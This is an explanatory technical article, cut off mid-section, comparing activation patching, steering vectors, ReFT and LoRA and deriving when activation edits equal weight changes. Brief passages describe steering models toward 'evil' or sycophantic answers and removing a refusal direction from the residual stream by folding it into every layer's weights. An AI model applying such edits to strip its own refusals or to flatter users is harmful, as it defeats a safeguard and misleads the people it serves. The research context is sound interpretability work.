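# Editing activations at chosen token positions versus adapting the whole model: how the two compare for steering and fine-tuning

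## What are activation patching, steering and whole-model adapters?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Fine-tuning changes a trained model's behaviour by changing its weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay the same for every input. Other methods, including activation patching, steering vectors and representation finetuning (ReFT), leave the weights alone and edit activations, the intermediate vectors that the network computes afresh for each input. They often edit activations at only a few words of the input. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most popular way to fine-tune with limited computing resources, adds a small trained correction to the weight matrices, and this correction normally acts on every word the model takes in or produces.

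Patching and LoRA differ in at least four respects, so a result that favours one of them is not enough to tell which difference mattered. Separating their effects requires some knowledge of what happens inside the model.

### From tokens to activations

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). A transformer looks up a vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A token's position is its place in the sequence. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation, or hidden representation.

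Each layer adds to these vectors rather than replacing them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all layers so far. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and "writes" to it by adding the result back in. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so an edit in the middle of the network is part of the input to every later layer.

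Each layer has two components. One, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes every position separately. The other, attention, carries information between positions. From each activation *x*, attention computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying *x* by three weight matrices. It compares the query at position *t* with the keys at positions 1 to *t*, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

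output at *t* = softmax(*q*ₜ *K*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*

Here *q*ₜ is the query, *K* and *V* stack the keys and values of positions 1 to *t*, *d*ₖ is the length of a key vector, and softmax turns scores into weights. The sum excludes later positions, a restriction called the causal mask, so an edit at position 5 can change what the model computes at position 5 and later, but not at earlier positions.

After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Only the scores at the last position are used to choose the next token.

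### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A language model generates an answer in two phases. In prefill, it processes all prompt tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it takes the newest token as input, produces the next one, and repeats.

The model doesn't have to process the whole text again at each decoding step. Because of the causal mask, later tokens can't change the keys and values of earlier ones, so the software stores these in a KV cache. *PrefillShare* (2026) describes each pass as taking new tokens and the existing cache, and returning a next token and additions to the cache. In prefill, the new tokens are the entire prompt and the cache is empty; in decode, there is one new token and the cache holds the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025) report in *Activated LoRA* that, for a text of *t* tokens, caching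 reduces attention from the order of *t*² operations per step to the order of *t*. However, the cache can take up a lot of memory. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management, gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters that stores about 320 KiB per token, or 40 GiB for a prompt of 128K tokens.

The two phases also differ in what limits their speed. Prefill processes many tokens at once, so it is limited by arithmetic, while decode processes one token per request and loads a large cache, so it is limited by memory traffic. Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues (2026) build on this difference in *PreFT*. When many users each have their own adapter (a small trained addition to a frozen model), running the adapters during decode is inefficient, so they propose adapters that act on the prompt and then switch off. Such adapters are prompt-only,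 or "prefill-only" in the paper's terms. Adapters that act on every prompt and generated token are all-position.

### One activation patch, step by step

Activation patching began as a way to measure which internal vectors cause a given output. The experiment needs two prompts that differ in one fact. Lincroft and colleagues use "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". Researchers call one prompt clean and the other corrupted, although the corrupted prompt need not contain an error. Here the Eiffel Tower prompt is clean.

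1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter notes the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" as a baseline.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer, say layer 20, the experimenter overwrites the activation at the last token of "Colosseum" with the saved layer-20 activation from "Tower". All other activations at that layer stay as they were, and the remaining layers run as usual.
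4. The experimenter compares the new scores with the baseline, then repeats the procedure for other layers and positions.

The last token of each name is a sensible place to start because, under the causal mask, it is the first position whose activations can depend on the whole name.

In the demonstration by Lincroft and colleagues, copying the layer-20 activation from "Tower" changes the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris". When they convert that activation directly into vocabulary scores, however, "France" ranks first and "Paris" only third. The copied activation still produces the answer "Paris" because the later layers process it further.

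*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of copying. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run, as above, tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the clean behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean one is necessary. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a component C produces the right output only if both A and B are intact. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run then has no effect because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone in the clean run breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough for C, restoring one works and corrupting one has no effect.

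A patch can also be sufficient to restore an answer without showing where the model computes it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two. Patching the neuron alone restores the answer because its clean value already reflects the information the head copied. Similarly, a successful patch at layer 20 shows that enough information about the landmark has reached that vector by layer 20, but the model may look the fact up at a different layer.

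A failed patch is also ambiguous, because the information may be at another position or the model may need several activations at once. Redundancy can also hide a component's role. In work that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, when researchers disabled an important component, others made up for about 70 per cent of the effect.

The experiment traces only what differs between the prompts. Both example prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so the parts of the model that handle English or recognise a question of place do not show up in the result. If the Eiffel Tower prompt were replaced with "Il Colosseo è dentro", the same procedure would trace the language of the prompt. The findings hold for the kind of prompt tested, and whether a trained edit would work well where a patch succeeded has to be tested separately.

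### Steering vectors

Steering uses the same access to activations for control. It replaces an activation *h* with

*h* + *αv*

where *v* is a fixed vector, the steering vector, and *α* is a number that sets its strength and sign. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, obtain *v* by subtraction: run the model on "Love" and on "Hate", and take the difference between the activations at one layer. No training is involved. With a vector for the topic of weddings, added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, more than 90 per cent of continuations contained wedding-related words, against about 2 per cent without it.

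A single pair of prompts gives a noisy direction, so *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) averages over many pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one is followed by the answer letter that matches the target behaviour (such as agreeing with the user) and the other by the letter that matches its opposite. The steering vector is the mean difference between the activations at the answer letter. Because the rest of the text is identical within a pair, much of what is unrelated to the behaviour cancels out.

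Although *v* is constant, adding it can change the output a great deal in one sentence and hardly at all in another. According to *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), the effect depends on the activation already present and on what the remaining layers compute from the sum.

The formula *h* + *αv* also doesn't specify at which token positions to add the vector, and practice varies. Turner and colleagues add their vectors at a subset of positions, while Panickssery and colleagues add theirs at every position after the user's prompt. According to *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), most earlier methods apply the same strength at every position they act on, or act only at the last prompt token. An instruction written into the prompt instead shifts activations strongly at some positions and barely at others, so the paper proposes a separate strength for each token.

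Papers can easily misreport which token positions a method edits. *ReFT* (2024), which introduced representation finetuning, lists Turner and colleagues' method as acting at all positions, which contradicts Turner and colleagues' own description.

### LoRA

LoRA starts from the weights. Much of a transformer's computation consists of multiplying an input vector *x* by a weight matrix *W*. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze *W* and add a second path beside it:

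*Wx* + *αBAx*

If *W* has *n* rows and *m* columns, then *A* has *r* rows and *m* columns, and *B* has *n* rows and *r* columns. The number *r*, the rank, is far smaller than *n* or *m*. *A* reduces the input to *r* numbers and *B* maps them to an output of size *n*, so the correction can point in at most *r* independent directions. The constant *α* scales the correction and is unrelated to the steering strength *α* above. Hu and colleagues write the scaling factor as *α*/*r*, but here *α* already includes the division by *r*. Training adjusts only *A* and *B*. *B* starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original.

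A square attention matrix in GPT-3 has 12,288 rows and columns, or about 151 million entries, while a rank-2 correction to it can be stored as 49,152 numbers. Hu and colleagues report that a rank of one or two can suffice even at this size. By adapting only the query and value matrices at rank 4, they cut the file stored for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB.

After training, *BA* can be multiplied out and added to *W*, so the adapter needs no extra computation at run time. The model applies the merged matrix to every token, so the correction applies at every position. "Whole-model adapter" is a loose description of LoRA, because the original experiments adapted only attention matrices and left the MLPs frozen. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues adapt both, in all layers.

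### Copied, added or learned

The term "patching" has no settled definition. Heimersheim and Nanda list interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation among its other names, while *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls it a "collective term" for techniques that manipulate activations. "Steering" is also used broadly, and *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) counts ReFT as a form of it. It is more useful to sort the methods by where the new activation comes from.

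Patching, in the narrow sense used here, copies a vector that the model computed on a real input. The vector occurs naturally in its original run, but its combination with the activations around it in the new run may not. Steering adds a fixed vector, scaled by *α*, to the activation. If *α* is large enough, the sum can be far from anything the model produces unaided, and Panickssery and colleagues found that larger multipliers degraded the quality of the text. ReFT freezes all the model's weights and trains a small function that takes in the current activation and returns a new one. The training aims to make the desired answers more probable.

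ReFT developed directly from activation patching. One refinement of patching takes only the part of an activation that lies in a chosen subspace and copies it from one run to another. LoReFT, the main variant in *ReFT*, also edits only a subspace, but it gets the new values from a trained linear function instead of a second run. The paper's experiments apply these edits to the first few and last few tokens of the prompt.

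### The adapter as a triple

*ReFT* defines an intervention by a function, a set of positions and a layer. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues widen this so that weight-based methods fit as well. Their adapter is a triple ⟨Φ, *F*, *P*⟩:

- Φ is the intervention function, which says how an output changes and contains the trained parameters;
- *F* is the set of target modules, the places in the network where the change happens;
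- *P* is the position set, the tokens at which it is active.

For a target module *f* with input *x*, the model uses Φ(*f*(*x*)) at positions in *P* and the unchanged *f*(*x*) everywhere else. For LoRA, *f* is multiplication by a weight matrix and Φ adds *αBAx*. (Φ then needs *x* as well as *f*(*x*), which the notation omits.) For ReFT, *f* returns the residual stream at some layer unchanged, and Φ is the learned edit. Steering can also be written in this form, with Φ(*h*) = *h* + *αv*, as can a patch if Φ may ignore its input and return a saved vector.

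Set out this way, the usual contrast between patching a few tokens and training a LoRA mixes four differences:

1. Activations or weights. The change applies to the residual stream itself, or to the matrices that compute what goes into it.
2. Some positions or all. A patch typically acts at one prompt token, and a standard LoRA at every token of the prompt and the answer.
3. Few layers or many. A patch or a steering vector usually enters at one layer, while LoRA often corrects several matrices in each layer.
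4. Constant or input-dependent change. Steering adds the same *αv* whatever the activation, whereas *BAx* varies with *x*. A patch is an odd case: it inserts a constant value, so the size of the change depends on what was there before.

You can't tell from a method's name which token positions it changes. LoRA, for example, can act at selected positions. Greenewald and colleagues apply it only from the start of a short sequence that invokes the adapter. They prove that every internal state before that point is identical to the base model's, so the adapter can reuse an existing KV cache. *Glance* (2026) applies the same idea to ranking documents and confirms the match in practice. With the adapter off for the shared text, the stored states of a small Qwen model matched the base model's bit for bit. *Split Personality Training* (2026) also keeps a LoRA off before a marker token. Lanpouthakoun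 and colleagues do the reverse, with the LoRA on for the prompt and off for the answer. Activation edits can also act at all positions, and the same team trains ReFT this way for comparison.

| Method | What Φ does | Where it acts | Position set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in the Eiffel Tower example | Replaces *h* with a saved activation | Residual stream, one layer | One prompt token |
| Steering, Panickssery and colleagues | Adds a fixed vector | Residual stream, one layer | Every token after the prompt |
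| ReFT, original form | Applies a learned function of *h* | Residual stream, chosen layers | First and last few prompt tokens |
| ReFT, all-position form | Applies a learned function of *h* | Residual stream, chosen layers | Every token |
| LoRA, standard form | Adds *αBAx* | Chosen weight matrices | Every token |
| LoRA, Greenewald and colleagues | Adds *BAx* | Attention matrices | Invocation sequence and everything after it |
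| LoRA, prompt-only form | Adds *αBAx* | Attention and MLP matrices, all layers | Every prompt token |

In 2024, *ReFT* justified its separate framework partly by arguing that existing parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods could not target specific token positions and necessarily changed every token. That was a fair description of the tools then available, but it no longer holds. According to *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025), by December 2025 the standard Hugging Face library for such adapters, PEFT, included the position-restricted LoRA of Greenewald and colleagues.

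## When is editing activations the same as changing weights?

Whether a method edits activations or weights is partly a matter of bookkeeping. Where a layer multiplies by a weight matrix *W*, the full operation is *Wz* + *c*. Here *z* is the vector that arrives at one token, and *c* is a bias, a vector that the layer adds whatever the input. (Many current models, Llama among them, leave the biases out, so *c* = 0.) Change the matrix to *W* + Δ*W* and the bias to *c* + Δ*c*, and the output at that token moves by

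Δ*Wz* + Δ*c*

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) uses this formula to put fine-tuning, LoRA and steering vectors in one family. Fine-tuning can change both terms, LoRA changes only the first, and steering changes only the second. Every weight change is therefore equivalent to an activation edit, since adding Δ*Wz* at each token has the same effect as changing the weights by Δ*W*. But a weight change can exactly reproduce an activation edit in only a few cases.

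### A constant vector is a bias

If a linear layer computes *Wz* + *c*, adding a steering vector *v* to its output at every position, in both the prompt and the answer, is the same as changing its bias from *c* to *c* + *v*. This holds for every input and any steering strength. If *W* is the last matrix of an MLP and its output goes straight into the residual stream, changing the bias is also the same as adding *v* to the residual stream after that layer.

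For example, let *W* have rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), let the bias *c* be (0, 1), and let two tokens have inputs (1, 0) and (1, 2). The layer outputs (1, 1) for the first token and (3, 5) for the second. Adding *v* = (2, −1) to both outputs gives (3, 0) and (5, 4). Changing the bias from (0, 1) to (2, 0) instead gives the same two vectors.

Adding a steering vector is equivalent to changing a bias only if the vector is added at every token position. Panickssery and colleagues add their vectors only at positions after the user's prompt, so no change to a bias can reproduce the effect.

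The equivalence also depends on where the bias is. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) considers a block that adds *f*(*Wh* + *c*) to the stream, where *f* is whatever the block still has to compute after the bias. A change to *c* reaches the stream only through *f*, so its effect can differ from token to token, and in training the bias receives a different gradient from a steering vector at the same layer. If *f* does nothing, the difference disappears. Gemma 3, for example, normalises an MLP's output before adding it to the stream. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) add their vectors before this normalisation, so each vector is a bias of the MLP but not a constant shift of the residual stream.

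Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, write that a constant offset cannot be absorbed into the weights, which seems to contradict Xu and colleagues. The disagreement is over whether a bias counts as a weight. Changing a weight matrix cannot by itself add a constant vector *v*, because Δ*W* times the zero vector is zero and *v* is not. A model without biases therefore needs a new parameter, and *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trains steering vectors as such parameters, one additive bias per layer. Ostermann and colleagues treat steering as a separate paradigm because it is reversible and leaves the parameters untouched. Those properties affect how engineers store a change and switch it off, but not what the model computes while the change is on.

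### A rank-1 LoRA is a steering vector of variable strength

At rank 1, LoRA's two matrices shrink to two vectors, *a* and *b*, and the weight change is Δ*W* = *b* *a*ᵀ. Applied to an input, it gives

Δ*Wz* = *b* (*a*ᵀ*z*)

The bracket is a single number, the dot product of *a* and *z*, so the adapter always adds the same direction *b*, in an amount that depends on the token. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026), a study of image and video generators, calls this "a steering vector with an input-dependent weight". A LoRA of rank *r* adds at most *r* such directions, each with its own strength.

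The table continues the example, with *b* equal to the steering vector (2, −1) and three choices of *a*.

| Change to the layer | Output for token 1, input (1, 0) | Output for token 2, input (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | (3, 5) |
| Constant vector (2, −1) | (3, 0) | (5, 4) |
| Rank-1 LoRA, *a* = (0, ½) | (1, 1), strength 0 | (5, 4), strength 1 |
| Rank-1 LoRA, *a* = (1, 0) | (3, 0), strength 1 | (5, 4), strength 1 |
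| Rank-1 LoRA, *a* = (1, −1) | (3, 0), strength 1 | (1, 6), strength −1 |

With *a* = (0, ½), the LoRA doesn't change the first token and changes the second exactly as the steering vector does. With *a* = (1, 0), it matches the steering vector on both tokens, because both inputs have a 1 in their first entry. With *a* = (1, −1), it pushes the two tokens in opposite directions.

How close a trained LoRA comes to a constant vector thus depends on the inputs it meets. If *μ* is the average input, then

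Δ*Wz* = Δ*Wμ* + Δ*W*(*z* − *μ*)

The first term is the same for every token, so a bias could replace it. Only the second term varies with the input.

Wang and colleagues looked at this split in practice. They trained rank-64 adapters on one MLP matrix of Gemma 3 12B, for tasks such as always choosing the riskier of two options. Then they recorded the vector the adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. For almost every pair of these 40 vectors, the cosine of the angle between them was close to 1 or −1. The adapter had 64 directions available and used little more than one. Since the comparison ignores sign and length, it shows that the adapters had come close to rank 1, but not that their strength was constant. (Whether a constant vector can replace such an adapter is a separate experiment.)

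### Converting between vectors and weight changes

Two recent methods convert one kind of change into the other, and both have to use an average input.

*Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) converts a steering vector into a rank-1 weight change *s* *w*ᵀ. Here *s* is the steering vector scaled to length one, and *w* combines the main input directions of the original matrix, with signs chosen so that *w*ᵀ*μ* is positive, where *μ* is the average input. At the average input, the change therefore moves the output in the steering direction. For any other input *z*, it also moves the output along *s*, but by *w*ᵀ*z*, which can be close to zero or negative. The strength of the edit therefore varies with the input, whereas adding the steering vector to the activations has a constant strength.

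The two kinds of edit also behave differently in tests. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the weight change raised a judge's score for "evil" answers from 0 to 63, while adding a vector at run time raised it to 14. For sycophancy in a Qwen model, both methods scored about 90. Perin and colleagues report results for each method at the strongest setting that kept the text coherent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of input dependence.

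In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) turn a LoRA into a steering vector. They multiply the LoRA update by a strength *s* and take the derivative of a layer's output with respect to *s* at *s* = 0. The derivative is a direction in activation space that differs from input to input, so they average it over a dataset to get the steering vector. The approximation introduces two errors. The layer's output isn't linear in *s*, which gives an error of order *s*², and the average is wrong for any input whose own derivative differs from it. They bound both errors by the size of the second derivatives of the layer's output, and they propose a way of combining LoRAs that keeps those derivatives small.

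### What a position set adds

A bias, a LoRA and an unmasked ReFT edit all apply the same function at every token. If two positions hold the same input vector *z*, then (*W* + Δ*W*)*z* + *c* + Δ*c* is the same at both, whatever Δ*W* and Δ*c* are. The same is true of a whole MLP, because it processes each position separately. Training the layer's weights, at any rank, therefore cannot make its outputs at the two positions differ.

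Editing activations only at chosen positions can give equal inputs different outputs. If both tokens in the example have the input (1, 2), adding the steering vector only at the first position gives the outputs (5, 4) and (3, 5). No single matrix and bias can produce these two outputs from the same input.

Different positions can receive equal inputs. Many models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which convey position by rotating queries and keys and leave the token vectors unchanged, so a word that appears twice enters the first layer as the same vector both times. Attention in that layer normally makes the two copies differ, because each averages over a different set of earlier tokens. But if the prompt is a single token repeated, with no special marker at the start, all the values are equal, so their weighted average is the same at every position however attention distributes its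 weight. The same argument then applies to each later layer. An adapter with the position set {3} can therefore change the third token of this prompt without changing the others, which an unmasked adapter cannot do.

Real prompts contain more information about position than a single repeated token does. If a distinct marker precedes the repeated token and attention is spread evenly, the marker gets a 1/*t* share at position *t*, so the output at each position reflects how far along it is. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) finds that models trained with RoPE readily distinguish a token at position 50 from the same token at position 100, although the encoding by itself conveys only distances. It attributes this to the causal mask, which makes the sum in the softmax depend on the query's position, and to residual-stream activations that vary with position.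 Content and position are also hard to separate in these models. The start marker usually receives a large share of the attention, and that attention follows the marker when it moves from the first position to the ninth.

Some transformers store position less plainly. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) trained probes to recover a token's position from its activations. In an encoder with RoPE, the probes explained between 6 and 32 per cent of the variance, depending on the layer, compared with up to 99 per cent in a version with absolute position embeddings. However, encoders lack the causal mask that supplies part of the signal in a language model, because their tokens attend in both directions.

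Since activations carry content and some information about position, training can make an adapter selective without a mask. For example, the LoRA with *a* = (0, ½) is applied at every position but changes only the second token. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, found similar selectivity in a large model. They trained a rank-1 LoRA on seven matrices in every layer of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, using written-out solutions to reasoning problems. This gives 448 strengths *a*ᵀ*z* for each token, and the researchers checked which tokens made each strength large. One was consistently large at the word "Wait" and the punctuation around it, another at single-letter variables and exponents in mathematics. These examples are hand-picked, and an automated classifier rated only 22 per cent of the 448 directions as having one clear meaning. The researchers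 also tried steering with the directions to test their causal role, but the results were inconclusive.

Linear selection of this kind fails when the inputs to be left alone span the whole space, because a linear adapter that leaves them all exactly alone does nothing to any input. Suppose the example had a third token with the input (0, 1), and the adapter had to leave both it and the first token, (1, 0), untouched. Both entries of *a* would have to be zero, and the second token, (1, 2), would get no change either, because its input is the first plus twice the third. A trained LoRA can get around this by making the unwanted changes small instead of zero. It can also use the nonlinear functions in the MLP, which may suppress a small change and let a large one through. A mask needs neither method, but it can't respond to content, because it acts at position 3 whatever token is there.

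### Why LoReFT does not fold into the weights

LoReFT edits an activation *h* by the formula

*h* + *R*ᵀ(*Sh* + *s* − *Rh*)

where *R* has *r* orthonormal rows that mark out a subspace, and *S* and *s* are a trained matrix and vector that supply the new values inside it. (*ReFT* writes *W* and *b* for *S* and *s*.) Collecting the terms in *h* gives

*Mh* + *k*, with *M* = *I* + *R*ᵀ(*S* − *R*) and *k* = *R*ᵀ*s*

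This is an affine map, a matrix *M* plus a constant *k*, just like a linear layer. If the edit acts at all positions, *k* is easy to merge into the model because it is a bias. *M* is harder to merge than a LoRA because it acts on the whole residual stream, including the old contents that arrive by the skip connection, the path on which a layer's input bypasses the layer's computation. *ReFT* notes in a footnote that LoRA cannot be applied to the residual stream, since the stream has no weights. Changing the last matrix before the edit alters only what that matrix adds to the stream, not the old contents.

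The remaining option is to leave the stream as it was and change the weights in every later layer. Leaving normalisation aside, each later matrix that reads from the stream would have to be multiplied by *M* on the right, with a correction for *k*. Each later matrix that writes to the stream would need *M*⁻¹ in front, to cancel the *M* applied when the next layer reads its output. The final matrix, which produces the vocabulary scores, would need *M* as well. These changes are possible only if *M* has an inverse.

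Even then, the match isn't exact, because transformers normalise the stream before each layer uses it. The common form divides each vector by its length, up to a constant factor. Suppose a rank-1 LoReFT edit in two dimensions doubles the first entry. A vector along either axis, in either direction, normalises to the same result with or without the edit. But the edit changes (1, 1) to (2, 1), which normalises to (0.89, 0.45) instead of (0.71, 0.71). To reproduce the edit, a matrix and bias placed after the normalisation would have to leave all the axis vectors unchanged. The only affine map that does so is the identity, which can't produce the shift at (1, 1).

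Glass and colleagues describe an activation edit that, unlike LoReFT's, can be folded exactly into the weights. To suppress a behaviour such as refusal, they remove a unit-length direction *d* from the stream at every layer, replacing *h* with *h* − *d*(*d*ᵀ*h*). The stream is a sum of contributions, so removing *d* from each contribution removes it from the sum. They therefore change every matrix that writes to the stream, including the token embeddings, from *W* to *W* − *dd*ᵀ*W*. Earlier layers never write *d*, so later layers have nothing to remove, and normalisation doesn't break the equivalence because the stream is identical in both versions. A LoReFT edit at layer 20 can't be folded in this way because layers 1 to 19 must still read the unedited stream.

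### Small changes in a gated MLP

If exact equality is rare, the next thing to ask is how close the two kinds of change come when both are small. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work this out for the gated MLP that Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use:

GLU(*h*) = *D*(φ(*Gh*) ⊙ *Uh*)

*G*, *U* and *D* are weight matrices, φ is a nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. *D* maps the vector *m* = φ(*Gh*) ⊙ *Uh* back to the size of the residual stream.

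First, shift the input of the MLP by a small Δ*h*. To first order, which means ignoring squares and products of small quantities, the output changes by

*D*[φ′(*Gh*) ⊙ *Uh* ⊙ (*G*Δ*h*) + φ(*Gh*) ⊙ (*U*Δ*h*)]

Now leave the input alone and change the three matrices slightly. The output changes by

(Δ*D*)*m* + *D*[φ′(*Gh*) ⊙ *Uh* ⊙ ((Δ*G*)*h*) + φ(*Gh*) ⊙ ((Δ*U*)*h*)]

The expressions in square brackets have the same form, with *G*Δ*h* in place of (Δ*G*)*h* and *U*Δ*h* in place of (Δ*U*)*h*. The activation edit has no counterpart to the term (Δ*D*)*m*, written (ΔW_d)m in the paper, which comes from retraining the last matrix.

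Having the same form does not guarantee that the two expressions match. For the brackets to agree part by part, one vector Δ*h* would have to satisfy both *G*Δ*h* = (Δ*G*)*h* and *U*Δ*h* = (Δ*U*)*h*. *G* and *U* usually have several times as many rows as Δ*h* has entries, so there is generally no exact solution. Matching only the totals would be enough and is easier, but a trained edit must do this for every token with one simple function.

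An edit after the MLP can supply the missing term directly, since it adds to the output that (Δ*D*)*m* would change. Adila and colleagues place the edit after the whole block, where the MLP's output has been added to the skip connection. Fine-tuning also changes attention, and an edit that takes only the MLP's output as its input misses much of that change. As evidence, they found that the MLP's output in a small Llama model was 40 to 70 per cent of the size of the block's output, depending on the layer. That suggests how much an edit restricted to the MLP might miss, but it compares only the sizes of outputs, and fine-tuning could still put most of its change into the MLP.

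In the extreme case where *D* is zero, the MLP outputs zero for every token, so an edit computed from that output can only add a constant. An edit after the block would still take the rest of the residual stream as input.

Moving the edit has a cost, too. After the block, the MLP's output is available only as part of a sum, so a linear edit there may be unable to reproduce a linear edit of the MLP's output alone. Adila and colleagues calculate the smallest possible relative error:

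Σᵢ (σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²) sin² θᵢ

Each σᵢ measures the strength of a pattern that the original edit produces across a set of tokens, and θᵢ is the angle between that pattern and the patterns available in the block's output. The error is small if tokens with similar MLP outputs also have similar block outputs. It is zero if the MLP's output and the rest of the stream lie in subspaces that share only the zero vector, because a projection can then separate them. According to the paper, this is uncommon in real models.

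### Functions that only one method can express

Moving the edit after the block doesn't make it equivalent to fine-tuning, even in one layer. Proposition 4.1 of Adila and colleagues concerns a simplified block that computes *x* + *W*₂*F*(*x*), where *F*(*x*) is the hidden vector of an MLP and stays fixed. Here, fine-tuning changes *W*₂, and steering multiplies the whole result by a matrix. Fine-tuning can reweight *F*(*x*) arbitrarily but can't change *x*, which arrives by the skip connection, while steering can rescale *x* only together with *F*(*x*).

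The paper's example has two output dimensions and uses ReLU, which returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The base model maps a number *x* to the vector (*x* + ReLU(*x*), 0). Fine-tuning can change this to (*x* + α₁ReLU(*x*), α₂ReLU(*x*)), and steering can change it to (β₁(*x* + ReLU(*x*)), β₂(*x* + ReLU(*x*))). In the first entry, fine-tuning can change the slope only for positive *x*, while steering multiplies the slopes for positive and negative *x* by the same factor.

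| | Slope for negative *x* | Slope for positive *x* |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 1 + α₁ |
| Steering | β₁ | 2β₁ |
| Both together | γ₁ | γ₁ + γ₂ |

Doubling the output requires a slope of 2 on the negative side and 4 on the positive side. Steering does this with β₁ = 2, but fine-tuning can't, because it can't change the slope of 1 on the negative side. Returning *x* itself requires a slope of 1 on both sides. Fine-tuning does this with α₁ = 0, but steering can't, because it always keeps the positive side's slope at twice the negative side's. The absolute value of *x* has slopes of −1 and 1, which only the two methods together can produce, with γ₁ = −1 and γ₂ = 2.

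The general proof constructs a given combination *Px* + *QF*(*x*) by using *P* as the steering matrix and replacing *W*₂ with *P*⁻¹*Q*. (The paper's appendix prints the inverse of *P* − *I* at this step, but substituting it back shows that *P*⁻¹ is needed.) This works whenever *P* has an inverse, which is why the paper describes the two methods together as able to represent "almost any" combination.

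The result depends on keeping *F* fixed. If training can also change the weights inside the MLP, and the MLP has enough hidden units, fine-tuning can express more. Two hidden units are enough to copy the input, since ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*) = *x*, and fine-tuning could then rescale *x*. Steering can also do better than in the example if *x* and *F*(*x*) point in different directions, though Adila and colleagues note that separating them might require matrices with very large entries.

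Training the two together also doesn't automatically give the benefits of both. Early in training, both adapters learn from the same remaining error. Adila and colleagues found that the main directions of their first updates nearly coincided in a Llama model, making the adapters largely redundant. To prevent this, they remove every direction that the LoRA uses from the steering adapter's output. On 100 prompts from Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, this made the shifts produced by the two adapters nearly perpendicular.

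### How far the theory reaches

Adila and colleagues describe their link between weights and activations as local and first-order. It can fail when the changes are large, and the derivation gives no threshold. In their one experimental check, linear and nonlinear adapters performed about equally well in Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion parameters or more. This is weak support, because an adapter can be linear in *h* and still make a large change. The benchmark results are on average within a point of full fine-tuning, but the edits were made both after the block and in every layer, so we can't tell how much each choice contributed.

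The analysis also treats one layer at a time. It assumes that an edit at a given layer can add whatever difference there is between the fine-tuned model's activation and the base model's. If a sufficiently simple edit can do this at each layer, then edits at all layers can reproduce the fine-tuned model. Most steering edits only one layer or a few, and the argument doesn't extend to that case.

The theory does not distinguish between token positions. The vector *h* belongs to a single token, and the same edit applies to every token. To match a fine-tuned model this way, the edit must supply the right difference at every token, including each answer token as the model generates it. A prompt-only edit is not applied to the answer tokens, so it can affect them only through attention to the edited prompt.

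## How can an edit to a few prompt tokens change a whole answer?

Once decoding starts, a prompt-only edit can affect the answer in two ways: through the keys and values it changed in the KV cache, and through any words already in the answer that the base model would not have written.

### From the edited tokens to the answer

Suppose a 32-layer model processes a 20-token prompt, and an edit changes the activations at positions 1, 2, 19 and 20 as they leave layer 15.

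1. Layers 1 to 15 have already run, so their keys and values are the same as the base model's at every position.
2. Layer 16 computes new queries, keys and values at the four edited positions. Positions 3 to 18 keep their old ones, but they attend to positions 1 and 2, whose keys and values have changed. Their activations therefore leave layer 16 slightly different.
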